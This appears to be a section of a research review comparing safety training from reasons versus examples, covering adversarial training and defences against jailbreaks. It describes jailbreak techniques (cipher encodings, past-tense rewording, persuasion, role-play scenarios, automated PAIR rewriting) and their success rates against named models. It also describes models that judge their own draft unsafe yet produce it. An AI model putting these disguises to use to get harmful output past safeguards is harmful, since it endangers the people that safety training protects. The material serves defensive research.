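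The researchers also examined saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. On the crosses, networks with maps closer to the outlines generally did better on the test. One exception was a network trained only on images with shuffled backgrounds, which generalised well even though its map still highlighted the marker.

Training with outlines again improved generalisation on X-rays, where the link between disease and the hospital or camera angle changed between training and testing. But the networks whose maps moved closest to the doctors' outlines didn't reliably generalise best. Viviano and colleagues suggest that failures may not always have a cause located in one part of the image. For instance, a difference in overall contrast between two hospitals' X-rays would affect the outlined region as much as the rest, so no outline could exclude it.

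More recent work measures reliance better. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) replaces raw gradients with relevance maps that trace a prediction backwards through the network, because gradients have technical limitations in current image models. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) introduces a method of training on given reasons that beat both gradient penalties and training without reasons on three data sets with misleading features. Better measurement doesn't remove the objection from the X-ray results, since a network can rely on the right evidence and still apply the wrong rule to it.

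### Selecting the evidence before deciding

A stricter design removes the irrelevant features before the model makes a prediction. One part of the model, the rationalizer, selects words or sentences from the input, and another part, the predictor, receives only that selection. If the rationalizer leaves out an attacker's sentence, that sentence can't mislead the predictor.

*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested such models on five tasks by adding text to the inputs, none of which had appeared in training. Random words and unrelated sentences lowered scores by only a point or two, but sentences written to resemble relevant evidence lowered them much more. On beer reviews, the score of a model that read everything fell from 93.8% to 59.5%, while the score of one that first selected its evidence fell only from 95.4% to 89.7%.

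The advantage reversed on hotel reviews, where the task was to judge whether a review praised the hotel's cleanliness. Under attack, the ordinary model fell to 79.3%, and the two models that selected evidence fell to 59.3% and 51.3%. When the added sentence described a car as "dirty" or "clean", one rationalizer selected that word 98.5% of the time. Narrowing the input made things worse because the predictor received the attacker's word with less of the genuine review around it.

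Both of these models had learned what to select using only the right answers as supervision. Chen and colleagues also trained a rationalizer on sentences that people had marked as evidence in FEVER, a task in which the model decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. An attack at the start of the passage lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 83.0% without this rationale supervision and from 90.2% to 84.9% with it. The supervised model was more accurate both with and without the attack, but the attack lowered its accuracy slightly more.

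| Selected under attack on FEVER | Share of cases, unsupervised | Accuracy, unsupervised | Share of cases, supervised | Accuracy, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and attack | 34% | 83.3% | 77% | 85.5% |
| Evidence only | 32% | 91.1% | 11% | 92.4% |
| Attack only | 22% | 73.6% | 12% | 74.1% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% | under 1% | 68.0% |

Supervision raised the share of cases in which the rationalizer found the real evidence from 66% to 88%, but it also raised the share in which the rationalizer selected the attacker's sentence from 56% to 88%. Rationale quality is usually measured by overlap with what people marked, and on ordinary text this measure reflects only the first change. A model can therefore score higher on it and still be easier to distract.

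The same thing happened on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. The supervised rationalizer matched human rationales better on unattacked text (a score of 36.1 against 15.8), but under attack it selected the inserted sentence 58.7% of the time, against 35.8% for the unsupervised one. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting to the human rationales. A likely mechanism is that people tend to mark sentences that share words with the question, so a rationalizer can match their choices by looking for shared words, which attack sentences also contain. If so, the underspecification problem has moved from the answer to the rationale, because the training marks fit both a rule that selects relevant sentences and a rule that selects sentences resembling the question.

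Supervision with human rationales did limited harm under attack. Averaged over attacks at the start and end of the passage, the supervised model lost 5.0 points on MultiRC and the unsupervised one lost 1.8, but their accuracy under attack was almost equal, at 63.7% and 63.6%. On FEVER, the supervised model averaged 81.4% under attack and the unsupervised one 82.6%. Supervision had improved accuracy on ordinary text, and the attacks largely cancelled that improvement.

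Training on examples of what to ignore helped more. The researchers inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and trained the rationalizer not to select them. The supervised model's average loss on FEVER then fell from 8.8 points to 3.9, and it selected only the evidence in 64% of cases, up from 11%. The random sentences helped against sentences tailored to each claim, even though they were unrelated to the claims themselves. In this experiment, crude examples taught the model part of the principle that was missing from the human marks.

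These attacks were not adaptive, and Chen and colleagues expected that stronger attacks, guided by a model's gradients, would probably break every model they tested. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) used gradients to change the selected rationale without changing the answer, and succeeded against all five types of model they tried. Training on human rationales didn't protect the selections, and models trained this way tended to select more meaningless words under attack. Adversarial training that protected the answers didn't significantly protect the rationales either.

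In one model of beer reviews, the rationale shifted towards punctuation and other meaningless tokens in 57% of the affected cases, while the answers stayed the same. This can happen because the rationalizer and predictor train together, so the predictor can adapt to a poor rationalizer and learn to predict from noise. The rationale can therefore change without changing the answer, even in a design meant to make the answer depend on it.

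### Writing the reason out

Some reasons don't correspond to any part of the input. A model can instead learn to state the reason in a sentence, which can also mention facts from outside the case. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) used this method with simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning to pick the odd one out of several objects.

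In one experiment, the correct object in training always differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture, so a rule based on any of these features earned the full reward. In testing, one object differed in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents that learned from reward alone mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature. Other agents also had to predict explanations that always mentioned the same feature, such as shape, and they chose by that feature more than 85% of the time. The reward had never favoured it over the other two, so the explanations determined which rule these agents learned.

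The agents benefited from the explanations only when they had to produce them. Receiving the explanations as input didn't improve performance, probably because an agent can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict. Explanations chosen at random from other situations didn't help either. The conditions were unusually favourable, however, because the simulation repeatedly supplied accurate explanations that named exactly the feature that decided the test.

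Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, applied the method to language models. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on four tasks, using 1,000 examples at a time, and selected the examples so that an irrelevant feature, the planted cue, predicted the answer perfectly. In one version, every post labelled offensive was long and every harmless one was short. The test sets had no such pattern. Some models learned to give only the answer, while others learned to write a human-style explanation first. The table gives accuracy on the test sets, and its planted-cue results are averages over four cues.

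| Task | No cue, answer only | No cue, with explanation | Planted cue, answer only | Planted cue, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentence makes sense | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Is the claim true | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| Does one sentence imply another | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Is the post offensive | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |

Explanations reduced the damage from the cues by 1.2, 9.1, 15.4 and 6.5 points on the four tasks. They helped most where the ordinary model had relied heavily on the cue, and they usually lowered accuracy slightly where there was no cue. In a follow-up on one task and one cue, explanations helped only when the correlation between cue and answer was above about 0.8.

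To find out whether the content of the explanations mattered, Ludan and colleagues shuffled them among examples with the same answer, so the model saw text of the same general style and length that had nothing to do with the case. On two tasks, genuine explanations raised accuracy by an average of 10.25 points over answers alone, and shuffled ones by 2.85. Roughly a quarter of the benefit therefore came from something other than their content. The researchers guess that having to write any explanation distracts the model from the cue. Explanations that GPT-3 itself wrote after seeing the right answers worked nearly as well as human ones.

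Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion after training more than 700 models. These came from three families of language models and had between 140 million and 774 million parameters. They studied cues already present in two standard data sets, such as the word "nobody" as a sign that two sentences contradict each other. On sentence pairs, written rationales made two of the three families more robust when there was little training data, but with more data they often made models less robust. Results on common-sense questions, the other task, were mixed.

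The content of the rationales mattered here as well. With 1,000 sentence pairs, genuine rationales raised one model's accuracy by 2.0 points on cases where the cues pointed to the wrong answer, while shuffled ones lowered it by 2.5. On common-sense questions, rationales that explained the right choice raised accuracy on such cases by 2.2 points, while rationales that correctly explained why the other choices were wrong lowered it by 3.7. Some of these differences are close to the margin of error, but truncating the longer rationales didn't remove the harm.

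Several differences between the two studies could account for the disagreement. GPT-3's largest version had 175 billion parameters, over 200 times as many as the largest model used by Ross, Peters and Marasović. The planted cues predicted the label perfectly in training, whereas natural cues are usually weaker. Ludan and colleagues also had the model write its explanation before the answer, so the explanation could influence the answer during the test. Ross, Peters and Marasović put the answer first, so any benefit had to come from what training changed inside the model.

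### Showing the reason through edited examples

Carefully chosen examples can also convey a reason. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton proposed counterfactually edited data for this purpose. A person takes a training example and changes only what is needed to make a different answer right. Walnut cake served to a guest with no allergy, the case that exposed the café's nut-word rule, is such an edit. *Mind the instructions* (2023) describes exposure to such counterexamples as an effective way to reduce a model's reliance on misleading patterns.

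The contrast examples from film reviews were made in a similar way but with less work, by deleting phrases instead of rewriting them. Deleting a phrase of praise only makes a favourable verdict less certain, while rewriting it as criticism gives a new example with a definite answer, so the rewritten example carries more information.

Edited examples, like any added cases, are limited by what their authors think of. If editors usually reverse an answer by adding "not", a model can learn to look for "not" and miss other ways the meaning could change. Relevant features that nobody edited stay the same across each pair, so the pairs provide no evidence that those features matter. Training on edited data can shift a model from one surface cue to another, as human marks did in the experiments on selecting evidence.

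Edited sentence pairs are also useful as a test. Ross, Peters and Marasović trained a model on 1,000 ordinary pairs, and its accuracy was 84.6% on unedited pairs but 71.2% on edited ones. Training with written rationales raised accuracy on the edited pairs by 1.75 points, a small part of the gap. The experiment didn't include training on edited pairs, so it can't show whether writing rationales or editing pairs is a better use of an annotator's time.

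### From small classifiers to current models

Apart from GPT-3, most of the language models in these experiments had under a billion parameters, and the image networks were smaller still. These models chose among a few labels and had little general knowledge to relate to a rationale. Their failures are good evidence that a training method can go wrong in a particular way, but poor evidence of how often a current model would fail. Each rationale also concerned a single case, whereas a principle such as "do not help anyone cause serious harm" has to be applied to cases that look nothing alike. The experiments barely tested that kind of generalization.

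Larger models generally gained more from written explanations. In the GPT-3 experiments, explanations raised average accuracy by 6.9 points in the largest model and 1.8 in the smallest. Without a planted cue, they lowered accuracy by 13.2 points in the smallest model and by less than two in the largest. Ross, Peters and Marasović saw a similar trend within each of their model families. This fits the idea that models with more knowledge benefit more from explanations. But the trend may not continue indefinitely, because a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters already got 95% of the largest model's gain.

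A more recent result, from October 2026, favours demonstrations over stated rules. In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model that reads text and images, to infer a rule from examples in its prompt. Each training case showed up to five images with their answers, then a new image to which the same rule applied. In one version of the training data, the model had to discover the rule itself. The other version was identical except that the prompt also stated the rule. The test used new tasks and never stated the rule.

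| Training | Accuracy with two demonstrations | Accuracy with four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 66.6% |
| Rule stated | 69.6% | 78.9% |
| Rule hidden | 74.5% | 88.6% |

Stating the rule during training cut the gain from 17.0 points to 12.1 with two demonstrations, and from 22.0 to 12.3 with four. The model trained this way had learned to read the rule from the prompt, but the test prompts didn't state one. It also lost less accuracy when the researchers shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, which suggests that it relied on the demonstrations less.

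This study tested learning from demonstrations, with no attacks, and each rule applied to a single puzzle. The model also only read the rule and never had to produce it. Explanations given this way did not help the agents of Lampinen and colleagues, which benefited only when they had to predict the explanations. If safety training works the same way, a model trained with a principle always in the prompt may learn to depend on its being there. Wang and colleagues avoided this by leaving their guidelines out of the training prompts, so their model had to produce the reasons itself.

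## Experiments with adversarial training against attacks it did not include

In the FEVER experiment, training a model to ignore random sentences protected it better against inserted attacks than training it on human rationales. The researchers picked the random sentences without checking which ones fooled the model. Adversarial training instead searches for inputs on which the current model fails, trains on them, and searches again. The café owner could do the same by working out each evening which order the assistant was most likely to get wrong, then having the assistant practise it. Researchers developed the method on image networks, for which they can define an attack exactly.

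### Training on the worst case

In image recognition, an adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people barely notice, if at all, but a network misclassifies it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed training against such pictures as a single objective:

min_θ E_(x,y)~D [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and D is the distribution they come from. θ is the network's parameters, and L is the loss. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, chosen from a set S of allowed changes. The inner max is the highest loss an allowed change can cause, and E is the average of this worst-case loss over the images. The outer min means that training adjusts θ to make that average as low as possible. If S contained only "no change", this would be ordinary training.

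Finding the exact worst change is too hard, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with a step-by-step search called projected gradient descent:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L) )

For each pixel, the gradient ∇_x L shows whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss. The search moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, S allows changes of up to 8, and α is 3. If brightening raises the loss, the pixel goes to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. The network then trains on the altered image with its original label. The next search runs against the updated network, so the examples change as the network does.

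Mądry and colleagues trained networks that reached over 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks in their tests. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no change in S can fool the network. In this work, S limited how much any single pixel could change, and the guarantee doesn't cover changes outside it. By choosing S, the researchers in effect chose a principle, that tiny changes to pixels don't change what a picture shows, but they gave the network only examples of it.

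### Attack types that training left out

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured robustness outside S. They trained 48 networks on photographs from 100 categories and attacked them in eight ways. The two standard attacks were L∞ attacks, which limit the change to any one pixel, and L2 attacks, which limit the overall size of the change. The other six included simulated fog and snow and elastic warping, and the networks in the table were not trained on any of these six. A score of 100 on an attack means a network did as well as the best networks trained specifically against that attack.

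| Training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Score, L∞ attacks | Score, L2 attacks | Average score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, changes up to 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, changes up to 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2 together | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Some robustness carried over, since every form of adversarial training at least doubled the average score on unseen attacks. But training against larger L∞ changes raised the score on L∞ attacks while cutting the unseen average by a quarter. A developer who tested only the attack used in training would have seen only the improvement. Training on both standard attacks used twice the computing power of L2 training and added 0.2 points.

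In an earlier study, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), training against strong elastic warping lowered accuracy against all four other types of attack.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that a trade-off of this kind is sometimes unavoidable. In their simplified task, each case has one strong clue, equal to +1 or −1, that usually matches the label, and many weak clues, which are noisy numbers shifted very slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each shifted by 0.02 with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 in the label's direction, with a standard deviation of 100, so a rule that uses the sum is right about 98% of the time.

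An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.04 moves the sum by 400 and reverses it, but hardly affects the strong clue. This defeats a classifier that relies on the sum. An attacker who can make changes adding up to 2 can flip the strong clue, which defeats a classifier that relies on that clue, but moves the sum by at most 2. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is the accuracy of always giving the same answer.

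Real photographs don't necessarily behave like this, and Tramèr and Boneh measured a milder trade-off on them. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against L∞ attacks classified 71.0% of images correctly under those attacks. Its accuracy fell to 8.7% when the attacker could choose between an L∞ change and a small rotation or shift. Training on both types raised this to 65.7%. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker mixed the two types within one image, so training on each type didn't fully prepare the network for the combination.

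In their experiments on handwritten digits, networks trained against three types of attack at once learned, in part, to make gradients uninformative. The gradient-based search then found few of the many inputs that still fooled the networks, and attacks that don't use gradients cut accuracy to about half. This resembles learning a surface cue, except that the networks had fitted the search procedure.

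### A broader set of allowed changes

Instead of adding attack types one by one, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, redefined S. They wanted it to contain every change that people can't see. No formula for human perception exists, so they approximated it with the distance

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖

where φ(x) is a list of the internal activations of an image network when it processes x. Two images are close if the network processes them in nearly the same way. In a study with about 14,000 judgements, this distance tracked how often people noticed a change (r = 0.94 for the best network). The rest of the training objective stayed the same.

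On photographs from 100 categories, the resulting network classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five tested attack types that it had not trained on. The figure was 12.3% for a network trained against L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained against L∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, training on perceptual changes alone scored 27.8%, better than the 21.4% from training directly on all four attacks used in the test.

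This robustness came with a drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 89.1% to 72.6%, and the strongest perceptual attack still reduced accuracy to 2.4%. The "unseen" attacks were also less new than the word suggests. Nearly all the images that were vulnerable to L2 or spatial attacks were also vulnerable to the perceptual attack, so the new definition of S mostly contained the old attacks. The definition was broad because it came closer to the reason the label should stay the same, which is that nobody can see a difference, and this better principle helped by generating better examples for training.

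Later work has broadened the tests more than it has improved robustness to unseen attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses 23 types of image change to study robustness to types absent from training. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) still describes the gains as limited, whether they come from new objectives, larger networks, combinations of networks or training on several threats.

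### Why language models are harder to cover

Nobody has written down a set S that contains every way to disguise a request. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that safety training leaves large gaps because pretraining uses far more varied text, which gives a model abilities that safety training doesn't cover. For example, a model may learn to read an unusual encoding and then follow a harmful request written in it, because every request it learned to refuse was in plain language. They call this mismatched generalization.

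They designed attacks around this idea and a second one, that the goal of following instructions can conflict with the goal of refusing harmful requests. The attacks worked on over 96% of the harmful prompts they tried on leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and on all 32 prompts drawn from the developers' own safety testing. Those models are long out of date, so these figures don't describe current ones.

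The argument has held up better. Each new ability gives attackers another way to disguise a request, and making a model larger widens the gap between its abilities and its safety training unless that training expands too. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This is a serious problem for training on examples alone, because someone has to supply examples for each new ability. In theory, a principle applies to every encoding, though the model still has to notice the harm in the decoded text.

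### Learning from one observed attack

If developers can't cover every attack in advance, they might still react quickly to new ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection a defence could gain from one successful example of each of six attack strategies. They had a language model adapt each example to other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. Five defences then used these imitations and ordinary user requests.

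The best defence was a separate classifier trained to screen requests before they reach the chat model. Averaged over three chat models, it cut the success of the six strategies by 99.6%. It cut the success of variants it hadn't seen by 93.6%, with only a small rise in refusals of ordinary requests. Its training data included requests from the same collection as the refusal test, which probably helped keep refusals low.

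These variants closely resembled the observed attacks. One hid requests in a different cipher, and another used more of the same kind of material. Their novelty therefore falls between the two mildest kinds, a new request in a known style and a new family of attacks. The defences still differed in how well they handled the variants. One alternative to the classifier filtered requests by text patterns that a language model had written. It did nearly as well as the classifier on the observed strategies but lost much more of its effect on the variants, as would be expected of a defence based on surface cues.

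The number of imitations mattered a great deal, so part of the benefit came from turning one example into many. The method works only after somebody notices the first successful attack, which may be too late if a single success does serious damage. Developers can also generate training examples for such classifiers from written rules, before any attack occurs.

### Training on internal activations

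Attacks that look very different may have similar effects inside a model. Researchers have found that many known jailbreaks suppress the same internal signal, which normally tracks how harmful a request is. If most attacks work this way, a defence could target this shared effect instead of the attacks' wording.

Latent adversarial training does this by moving the worst-case search inside the network:

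min_θ E [ max_(‖δ‖≤ε) L( g_θ( f_θ(x) + δ ), y ) ]

The early layers f_θ turn a request x into activations, and the later layers g_θ turn those into a response. The change δ now applies to the activations, and its size is limited to ε. The response the model should give, such as a refusal, is y. The search looks for the δ that makes y least likely, and training teaches the model to give y anyway. Nobody has to write an attack that would cause δ, and some values of δ may not correspond to any possible request.

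Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, trains a model without searching for attacks. It compares the model's activations during training with those of a frozen copy of the original. On harmful text, training lowers the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. On harmless text, training keeps the two sets close together. The aim is for a model that starts producing harmful content to lose the internal states it needs to continue, whatever attack was used.

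Both ideas make a strong case for training on examples, because they are meant to cover all attacks through what the attacks have in common, but neither has stopped new attacks. Peng and colleagues report that people publicly broke representation rerouting within hours of its release. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* describes an attacker model that started from ideas in published research and learned new strategies. Its attacks succeeded 73% of the time against a model defended by rerouting and, when transferred, 57% of the time against one defended by latent adversarial training.

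The likely explanation is that new attacks produce activations unlike those covered in training, which would be the same problem as with the set S, but in activation space. Related defences adjust a model's activations while it answers. *Steering Beyond the Support* attributes these defences' failures on unseen attacks to their dependence on a fixed set of known attacks. It proposes training on attack activations simulated without knowledge of any attack strategy.

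### The same answer with and without the disguise

A model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request may comply when the same request is placed in a story. Consistency training pairs a plain request with a disguised version of it and trains the model to respond to the disguised version as it does to the plain one. The pairs include no explanation of why the disguise is irrelevant.

In the simpler form of the method, the model first answers the plain request, and fine-tuning then pairs that recorded answer with the disguised request. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, suspected that models trained this way memorize the surface form of the training data. In their version, the model writes its own response to the disguised request at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, the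 teacher, has only the plain request and scores that response token by token, a token being a word or part of one. The score for token t is

r_t = log π_θ(y_t | y_<t, x̃) − log π_T(y_t | y_<t, x)

where x̃ is the disguised request, x is the plain one, y_t is the token and y_<t is the response so far. The model in training gives the token probability π_θ, and the teacher gives it π_T. Suppose the model opens with "Sure", to which it gives a probability of 0.60, while the teacher gives it 0.006. The score is then log(100), or 4.6, and training makes that opening much less likely. As in adversarial training, the corrections apply to mistakes the model is making now.

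Han and colleagues trained three open-weight models on 100 harmful requests and their disguised versions, then tested them with an adaptive attacker. They trained the attacker, another language model, separately against each defended model. It had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests that neither it nor the defended model had trained on.

| Model | Consistency training | Attack success | Science questions | Maths problems |
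|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% |
| | Recorded answers | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% |
| | Own responses | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% |
| | Recorded answers | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% |
| | Own responses | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% |
| | Recorded answers | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| | Own responses | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% |

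The study's text gives somewhat different averages for the models trained on recorded answers, but the ranking is the same. Training that scored a model's own responses nearly eliminated successful attacks. Training on recorded answers did the same for gpt-oss-20b, but only by damaging the model so badly that it scored far below the 25% that guessing would earn on four-choice science questions. Even with the better method, Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points on both tests, and Qwen3-4B's score on a separate test of following instructions precisely fell from 84.3% to 68.4%.

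Few defences do this well against an attacker that adapts. But every disguise in training used role-play or an invented scenario, and the attacker started from examples of the same kind. The experiment shows that the models learned to ignore new versions of such disguises, even when these were optimized against them, but it doesn't show how the models would respond to other kinds of disguise, such as ciphers.

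In another experiment by Han and colleagues, when a user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, models adopted it 15.4% of the time on average before training. Training on recorded answers reduced this to 11.2%, and training on the models' own responses reduced it to 8.1%.

In the remaining experiment, the teacher's prompt included a relevant safety fact, for example that toddlers shouldn't eat whole cherry tomatoes, and the model in training had to bring up the danger without that prompt. The test used facts from different areas of safety, so remembering the training facts wasn't enough. Training the model on its own responses worked better than training it on recorded answers in two of the three models and equally well in the third. This comes close to teaching the principle that a helpful answer mentions relevant dangers. It also avoids the weakness Shabtay and colleagues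 found in their model, which needed the rule in its prompt. However, the method can't add knowledge, and if the original model complies with the plain request, there is no good response to copy.

### When training on examples transfers

Training on more varied examples helps if the new examples differ in relevant ways. Adding L∞ attacks to L2 training brought almost no improvement, but Kang and colleagues also tested a network trained on random mixtures of simple image edits, without any attacks. It averaged 23.2 on the six unseen attacks, compared with 13.2 for the same network trained without the edits. That is far less robustness than adversarial training gave, but accuracy on ordinary images didn't fall.

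Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks of language models are mostly recombinations of a limited set of skills that earlier jailbreaks used. They report that a compact dictionary of these skills can closely reconstruct unseen attacks, and that training on diverse combinations of the skills generalizes well to those attacks. If they are right, developers can prepare for many new families of attacks by training on the skills they combine. A held-out family would also be a weaker test than it looks, because training may have covered everything in it except the combination. An attack built on a new skill, perhaps one that comes with a new model ability, would still get through.

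The part of the network that training changes may matter more than the variety of attacks in the training data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales a few attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text. One version trained on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, and jailbreaks found by automated search, and another trained only on plain harmful requests.

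| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 96.58% | 10.08% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 10.32% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32% | 11.12% |
| Automated jailbreaks only | 97.18% | 11.44% |

Leaving every disguised attack out of training made almost no difference. The refusal-trained models of Wang and colleagues were also trained on plain requests, but did poorly on disguised ones. The two studies used different models and attacks, so the contrast is only suggestive. It fits the idea that a model already knows enough to recognise a disguised request, and that a narrow change in the right place can put that knowledge to use. The adversarial training result is the best here on held-out attacks for training without reasons, but the quick defeat of representation rerouting shows that a defence can look strong until someone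 tries hard to break it.

Results from a single model also need caution. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models, repeating each pretraining recipe with three random seeds and giving every model the same kind of safety training. When two models came from the same pretraining run, their rates of non-refusal across jailbreak prompts correlated at 0.984. When only the pretraining seed differed, the correlation fell to 0.811, and changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.779. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in just 27% of pairs that differed only in pretraining seed. Safety training therefore underspecifies which jailbreaks a model will resist. This affects comparisons with reasoning-based training as much as tests of a single defence, because a method's lead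 on one model against a handful of attacks may come partly from that model's seed.

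## Controlled comparisons on open-weight language models

To compare the two methods, researchers can train copies of one model on the same harmful requests and vary only the response each copy learns to write. One copy learns a bare refusal, and another learns to reason from rules before refusing. Several groups have done this with open-weight models, mostly of about eight billion parameters, and then tested the copies on types of attack the training requests didn't include.

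### Reasoning from guidelines

Wang and colleagues called their method Safety Reasoning with Guidelines. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer up to 5,000 plainly worded harmful requests by following their guidelines, then used two other models to filter the results. Under the guidelines, GPT-4o was to reason step by step, reflect regularly, give a safety score between 0 and 1 after each reflection, and revise its final answer based on those scores.

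The training examples left the guidelines out, so the new model had to learn to reason this way without being told to. Let x be the request, T the reasoning and y the final answer. Refusal training raises p(y | x), the probability of the refusal given the request. The new method raises

p(T, y | x) = p(T | x) · p(y | x, T)

The first factor is the probability of writing that reasoning, and the second is the probability of refusing after writing it. A single word in the request might be enough to predict a refusal, but to predict a page of reasoning about the request, the model has to use more of its input.

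The refusal-trained copies learned from the same harmful requests, and GPT-4o also wrote the refusals. Both training sets included 30,000 ordinary requests. The table gives attack success rates for Llama models of two sizes.

| Attack | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful requests) | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak templates | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
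| Cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

Across the four disguises, reasoning cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 16% in the smaller model and from 69% to 15% in the larger one. The persuasion test had only 50 requests, so the 44% has a margin of error of about 14 points, but the gap is much wider than that. After refusal training, the larger model was more vulnerable than the smaller one to templates and ciphers. We would expect this from Wei and colleagues' argument, since a more able model can follow more kinds of disguised request.

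Adding more refusals of the same kind didn't close the gap. When the researchers increased the harmful requests from 800 to 5,000 and the ordinary ones from 2,500 to 30,000, the smaller refusal-trained model improved on past-tense requests but got worse on the other three disguises. The reasoning model improved on all four, and the success rate of persuasion attacks against it fell from 72% to 44%. With the smaller data set, that rate had been only 12 points lower than the refusal-trained model's.

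The results were similar for Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models, with one exception. After training on the smaller data set, the Gemma model complied with 39% of plain harmful requests if it had learned to reason and 30.5% if it had learned bare refusals.

Wang and colleagues also added the guidelines in stages, using the smaller data set. The first version asked only for step-by-step reasoning, with no safety checks. It cut the success rate of the cipher attack from 50% to 2.5%, but that of jailbreak templates only from 31.5% to 30%. Adding reflection and safety scores lowered the templates' success rate to 11%, and adding the instruction to revise the answer lowered it to 4.5%. One model at the middle stage correctly gave its own draft a safety score of 0 but still produced the harmful answer.

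The evaluation covered maths, coding and software tool use, but not over-refusal, so some of the improvement could have come from a greater readiness to refuse anything suspicious.

### Did the refusal-trained models already know enough?

Wang and colleagues think refusal training leaves a model with safety knowledge it doesn't use. To test this, they sampled many responses to each attack and counted the attack as successful only if every response was unsafe. With 64 responses per attack, the success rate against the smaller refusal-trained model fell to 5% for templates, 16.5% for the cipher, 20% for past tense and 32% for persuasion. The model could evidently produce a safe response to most of these attacks, even when its most likely response was harmful.

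This is weaker evidence of knowledge than it may appear. If a model refused 5% of requests at random, whatever their content, the chance of at least one refusal in 64 tries would be 1 − 0.95^64, or 96%, so its attack success rate on this measure would be about 4%. Sampling 64 responses to harmless requests as well would show whether refusals depend on harm. The measure is also a poor guide to security, because an attacker who can try 64 times needs only one harmful answer.

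Another of their experiments supports the claim better. It used PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request based on the target model's replies. PAIR succeeded on 96% of requests against the smaller refusal-trained model and 94% against the larger one, compared with 68% and 58% against the models trained to reason. The researchers noticed that most of the successful prompts used an invented role or scenario. They added a sentence before each request telling the model to keep safety and ethics in mind even in virtual situations.

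| Model | PAIR success | PAIR success with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, refusals | 96% | 96% |
| 70B, refusals | 94% | 84% |
| 8B, reasoning | 68% | 14% |
| 70B, reasoning | 58% | 4% |

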